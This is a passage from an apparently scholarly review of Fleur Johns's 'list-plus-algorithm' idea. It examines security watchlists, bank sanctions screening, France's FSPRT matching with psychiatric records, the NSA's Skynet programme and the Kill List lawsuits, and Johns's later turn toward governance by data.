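Besides citing secrecy and complexity, Johns argues that a published list is a snapshot of data that keep changing, so by the time a lawyer has obtained an explanation, the system may be working differently. Anwar and Klonowska quote a related passage in which she attributes to international lawyers the assumption that lists are as "orderly, stable, and predictable as possible". Her argument about timing is strong for a border system that recalculates its clusters every day, but weaker for the 1267 List and CITES, where an entry can stay the same for years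 and a person or a government has plenty of time to challenge it.

As an alternative, Johns calls for "horizontal inquiry and organising" (p. 143), in which people sorted by the same system would compare what happened to them. In an example from the 2014 essay, some European governments kept unpublished lists of "safe" countries, whose citizens they expected to have no good claim to asylum. Migration advocates worked out which countries were listed by looking at how the authorities treated applicants from different places. Johns also suggests that people might deliberately provoke false alarms to find out what a system reacts to, which would be risky at a border.

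The same approach could work for ETIAS, within limits. Suppose that ten refused applicants compare their forms and find that eight live in the same city. They can't tell whether living there counted against them without knowing how many applicants from that city were approved. Approved applicants, however, have little reason to join a campaign. Lawyers or charities with many clients would be better placed to collect both refusals and approvals.

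Johns seems to want engaging with lists to be more than a method of investigation. De Goede and colleagues report her hope that it might prompt reflection on "our own responsibilities and capacities for association". For instance, some passengers in her essay have paid an annual fee for faster screening. They belong to the same system as the people in the slow queue, and on her view they might ask what they owe those people. She doesn't explain why they would give up their advantage.

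Disclosure, reasons and appeals remain more useful to someone in immediate trouble than comparing experiences with other listed people. A man whose bank account is frozen needs his name off the list so that he can pay his rent. Anwar and Klonowska object that this kind of redress treats a person as simply on or off a list, whereas suspicion comes in degrees and spreads between databases. They are right about much security work, and a successful appeal against one entry may leave copies of the data elsewhere. But an asset freeze either applies or does not, so a remedy with only two outcomes is right for the person whose assets are frozen.

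Horizontal inquiry also depends on some disclosure. The researchers who found 904 species outside CITES could compare the Red List with the treaty's appendices because both are public. Their comparison, which did not require inspecting any distribution model, is close in spirit to what Johns recommends. People on a secret watchlist cannot make such a comparison, because they do not know who else is on it, or even that they are on it themselves.

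The Ombudsperson's record is the best evidence that individual review works, but it cannot show how well review works against algorithms, because the published totals do not separate people whom a state first noticed through an automated search from people whom an informant named or a court convicted. Johns's pessimism would have strong support if the first group won their petitions less often because nobody could reconstruct the search, while a higher success rate would mean that ordinary legal review is a better answer to the list-plus-algorithm than she allows.

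## Later studies, citations and Johns's change of emphasis

Most of the evidence about how particular lists work comes from other researchers. Two pairs published in the same special issue as Johns, and nine years later a third pair applied her term to two secret security systems. None of the pairs set out to test whether the list-plus-algorithm is displacing other forms of law, but their studies all help show how lists connect with other data.

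### Security agencies and banks

In *The Politics of Security Lists*, de Goede and Sullivan (2016) describe security lists as "inscription devices". The term comes from the sociology of science, where it means equipment that turns laboratory events into marks on paper that scientists can compare and pass around. De Goede and Sullivan apply it to watchlists, sanctions lists and private risk databases, drawing on official documents, journalism and earlier research. Their main finding is that such lists help to create the categories they appear to describe. They argue that the UN list did this with Al-Qaida.

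De Goede and Sullivan also trace how names move between American lists. In August 2014 a classified master database called TIDE held over 1.1 million entries. An unclassified extract went into a screening database of about 680,000 names, which supplied the no-fly list and a list of passengers for closer screening. The screening database gave front-line staff no grounds for any entry. One official might set the criteria, a second apply them, a third check the result and a fourth stop the passenger. De Goede and Sullivan point out that judicial review presupposes a single decision by one authority, which is hard to find when so many people have contributed. This gives some support to Johns's doubt that people who notice a harm can get it corrected.

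Amicelle and Jacobsen (2016), in *The cross-colonization of finance and security through lists*, studied banks empirically in the United Kingdom and India, where they have to deal with hundreds of sanctions lists, watchlists and regulatory lists. They argue that banks adapt security lists to their own purposes, which changes both what the lists are and how much power the banks have. They reject the idea that either security officials have taken over finance or financiers have taken over security. A list that diplomats drew up to isolate a terrorist group might become, inside a bank, one of many tools for deciding which customers to accept. Johns's definition of global governance includes private firms, and this study is good evidence that they do more than carry out orders.

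### France's FSPRT watchlist

Anwar and Klonowska use the term "list-plus-algorithm" for systems that Johns did not study. Their first case is the FSPRT, a watchlist of people suspected of Islamist radicalisation that the French government opened in 2015 after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They read more than ten press reports published between 2017 and 2023, as well as government reports and legislative debates.

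At its peak in 2018 the list held more than 20,000 names. The domestic intelligence service followed about 11,000 people in the top segment through phone taps, location data and online monitoring. A different intelligence unit was responsible for another 4,000 in a middle segment, and local bodies watched those in the lowest rank. By the last public update, in 2020, the authorities were actively monitoring 8,000 people, but the list still held about 22,000 names, partly because the state keeps a person's data for five years after closing the file.

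These numbers fit poorly with Anwar and Klonowska's claim that terrorist databases and surveillance continue to expand. The total hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, and the number of people under active monitoring fell. Their argument about how long suspicion lasts is stronger, since nearly two thirds of the people still listed in 2020 were no longer under active monitoring.

The algorithm's role in this watchlist is also less certain than the term suggests. A French law of 2015 lets the intelligence services run software on telecom companies' networks to look for suspicious patterns in metadata, such as who called whom and when. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the prime minister can order the companies to identify the person behind it, who may then be put on the FSPRT. But an interior minister who spoke of tracking 11,700 people in real time with a "very powerful algorithm"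 was referring to another watchlist, the S-list. Anwar and Klonowska call it "safe to assume" that the two lists rely on similar software.

Relatives, teachers and employers report many of the people who come to the authorities' attention. The exact indicators are secret, but Anwar and Klonowska compiled thirteen from public statements, including suddenly sleeping on the floor, resenting dogs and prohibiting music. A parent might notice these signs, which phone metadata would not reveal. The FSPRT therefore seems to depend at least as much on denunciation, an old technique, as on pattern-finding software.

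### Matching suspects with psychiatric patients

The best-documented automated step in the French case is a comparison of the FSPRT with psychiatric records, including those of patients committed against their will. A decree authorised this comparison in 2019. Every day, and whenever either database gains an entry, software compares surnames, first names and dates of birth. If all three match, an officer on the hospital side begins a "removal of doubt" procedure to check that both entries refer to the same person. Once the officer confirms this, the intelligence services learn of the match and the psychiatric data go to the FSPRT.

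That check matters because unrelated people can share all three details. Suppose the watchlist has 22,000 names and the psychiatric register 100,000, which makes 2.2 billion possible pairs. If any two unrelated people have a one in 100 million chance of doing so, about 22 pairs will match by coincidence. A careless check could attribute somebody else's psychiatric history to any of the watchlisted people in those pairs.

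France's data protection authority, the CNIL, objected that the rules barely regulated this check, which officials could in theory carry out by telephone. It also objected that doctors had collected the data for treatment and that transferring it breached medical confidentiality. The government made minor changes, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, allowed the scheme to continue.

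The software simply checks whether three details are identical, without using clusters or risk scores or learning from past cases. Studying only the algorithm would reveal little to criticise, because the important decision was to let hospital data reach the intelligence services at all. The case also counts against a strong reading of Johns's displacement thesis, since a decree created the link and a court upheld it.

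### Skynet and the Kill List

Skynet, the American programme that learned from the phone records of known Al-Qaeda couriers, is much closer to the shifting patterns in Johns's essay. For this case Anwar and Klonowska rely mainly on slides that Edward Snowden leaked and *The Intercept* published in May 2015. The National Security Agency's analysts assumed that different couriers used phones in similar ways. They found that known couriers travelled more and made more outgoing calls each day than typical phone users in Pakistan. The software also treated low phone use, frequent powering off and regular visits to airports as courier-like.

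A model can reasonably use both frequent calls and low phone use, because the meaning of each may depend on other details. But the list shows how many ordinary habits could count against someone. The slides also suggest that analysts kept adjusting the software until the people it ranked highest matched their expectations, which is a weak test because it favors results that confirm what analysts already believe.

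Anwar and Klonowska conclude that association through data widens suspicion beyond a suspect's family and friends. Their documents support this if "widens" means that more kinds of fact can count against a person, including a stay in hospital or a phone switched off at night. Establishing whether more people come under suspicion would require knowing whom the authorities would have listed without the software, and how many of the people it flagged were harmless. Press reports and leaked slides cannot show this. They also cannot show whether Skynet is still running, since little credible information about it has appeared since 2016.

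Anwar and Klonowska also connect Skynet with the "Kill List", the informal name for the people the United States has approved for lethal action. The slides show software picking out suspects, but they don't show that officials used its results to choose targets. De Goede and Sullivan quote a former American official who said that judgments about targets rested mostly on human intelligence, and a former drone operator who said that strikes were really aimed at phones. On these accounts, phone data may have helped to locate people whom officials had already chosen.

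The journalists Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem sued in 2017 to challenge the Kill List. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Zaidan v. Trump*, Kareem had been the victim or near victim of at least five bombings in Syria. Zaidan had learned that his name was on a list of suspected terrorists, and he inferred from this that he was also on the Kill List. Anwar and Klonowska make some errors in summarizing the case. They write that the journalists sought a remedy in 2019 and that Zaidan reported at least five drone attacks near him. They also write that the court dismissed the case for lack of evidence.

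In 2018 the district court dismissed Zaidan's claims because he had not adequately alleged a link between Skynet and the Kill List. It found Kareem's allegation plausible and let three of his counts proceed, but held that three others raised political questions it could not decide, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Kareem v. Haspel*. The district court dismissed the remaining counts in September 2019, after the government invoked the state secrets privilege to withhold information, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*. Klehm (2021) reports in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* that the appeal court threw the case out in January 2021 on the different ground that Kareem lacked standing. Standing requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy.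 The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason.

No court decided whether either man was on the list. The phrase "lack of evidence" suggests that judges weighed the proof and found it insufficient, but they stopped both claims before that stage. The litigation therefore supports Johns's argument about secrecy better than Anwar and Klonowska's account of the litigation does. Zaidan's claim failed because he could not show a connection between an algorithm's results and a list, and the government held the information that might have shown one.

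Gavin Sullivan later looked more closely at the people who make such connections. *Global Listing Technologies and the Politics of Expertise*, a chapter of his book *The Law of the List* (2020), studies the small team of experts who help the UN committee run the 1267 List. They meet national intelligence officials to find potential names, and they work with Interpol and aviation bodies so that the list can be used with police and passenger data. The chapter provides stronger evidence of how officials join a list to other systems than leaked slides do, although it concerns a less secretive institution.

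### How scholars have used the article

Scholars of security and international law have used Johns's article in different ways. De Goede and Sullivan follow her in focusing on the list itself, but they draw on Louise Amoore's work to explain how lists combine with algorithms. They contrast lists, to which items can keep being added, with algorithms, which produce a conclusion when certain conditions are met, and argue that security databases increasingly work in both ways.

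Anwar and Klonowska cite the article in four footnotes. Two support the general statements that lists bring people into legal relations and that machine learning increasingly accompanies lists. In the other two, which matter more to their argument, they use Johns's criticism of lawyers who expect lists to be orderly as a reason to study real systems, and they end by endorsing her call for horizontal inquiry. They do not examine whether lists and algorithms are displacing treaties or judgments, and much of their article describes how statutes, decrees and loosely worded rules on armed force make the lists possible.

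On 25 April 2024, Crossref, an index of scholarly publications, recorded 24 works citing a later article by Johns, *Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* (2017). This count is easy to mistake for the 2016 article's, but it does not measure that article's influence.

Johns's article is not on Tarleton Gillespie and Nick Seaver's extensive reading list on critical algorithm studies, which is social research on how people make and use algorithms and the power algorithms have. They last updated the list on 15 December 2016, several months after the article appeared. The list covers legal studies and includes work on related subjects, such as an article by Irus Braverman on databases and population models in wildlife conservation.

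The omission is weak evidence that researchers on algorithms ignored Johns. Gillespie and Seaver called their list unfinished and added many works that readers suggested, often ones the readers had written. They also said the field was growing so fast that scholars often published without referring to related work in other disciplines. An article by an international lawyer in a geography journal, in an issue about lists, would have been easy to miss.

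### From algorithms to data

Johns's 2017 article opens in 2002 at a repatriation centre in Pakistan. A woman whom Johns calls Amena asked the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, for cash and supplies to help her family return to Afghanistan. Staff photographed her eye, an alarm sounded, and officials turned her down because the iris-recognition software indicated that she had already received help that year. She admitted that she had applied several times because relatives had pressured her.

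Johns asks who does the work of detecting and verifying facts for international law, rather than presenting the software, which needed records of earlier applicants' eyes, as another list joined to an algorithm. According to her abstract, automation is changing who can take part in this work and how people can contest the results, which shifts power. An official who doubts a story can ask further questions, but may be less inclined to doubt a machine. In *Introduction to Symposium on Fleur Johns*, Del Mar points to the naive belief among officials in the field that the machine could not make a mistake. In her notes, Johns cites criticism of UNHCR for failing to disclose the risk of false matches.

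The article's other case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses satellite images to look for signs of nuclear activity. Johns thus gave detailed cases from humanitarian aid and nuclear non-proliferation, the two fields her 2014 essay had left undeveloped, but used them for a different argument.

The *American Journal of International Law*'s online companion published five responses to the 2017 article. They include Sullivan's *Taking on the Technicalities of International Law* (2017) and Culver's *Sensing Possibility in International Law* (2017), neither of which criticizes the list-plus-algorithm. Culver asks whether the practices Johns describes show regional forms of international law rather than a single global one. A critic could also ask this about Johns's 2016 claim about "global governance".

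In 2021 Johns surveyed research on governance by data. She described states and international organisations turning from governing populations towards collecting and analysing mixed data stores and live data flows, many of which do not come from states. Lists were no longer central to her description. Her 2023 book on digital humanitarianism, *#Help*, concentrates on interfaces, the points where people and digital systems meet.

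Johns explains part of this change in her 2026 interview with Zhonghua Du. After models had led her to algorithms, she became "increasingly unsure" about taking the algorithm as her starting point. She thought it more promising to study the data from which algorithms learn, including where the data come from, where they go and who is entitled to them. She told Du that she still learns a great deal from research on algorithms. She does not mention the 2016 article in this passage, so it would be wrong to read the passage as a retraction. Her doubt also applies to only half of the pairing, since in 2016 she had started from the list as well.

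Johns's later approach suits the French and American cases better than her earlier one. In the French case, the algorithm that compares psychiatric and terrorist records is trivial, and the harm depends on who may receive the data. In the American case, Zaidan's claim depended on whether information had passed from Skynet to the Kill List.

The older approach still has a practical advantage, because a list gives a person something specific to challenge. The UN's Ombudsperson can recommend removing a name from a list, but a flow of data between a hospital and an intelligence service has no single entry that could be removed to solve the problem. A lawyer might try to stop the transfer, as the challengers in France did, but would then be challenging a whole system on behalf of everyone in it.

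A multi-author book, *Global Governance by Data: Infrastructures of Algorithmic Rule* (2026), shows how far the wider field has moved in the same direction. Cambridge University Press scheduled the 344-page open-access volume for July 2026. The publisher's description covers labour, media, migration, the environment, security and war, but does not mention lists. It also raises the question of how "people, places, and things are drawn into legal relation". Johns asked almost the same question about the list-plus-algorithm in her 2015 abstract.
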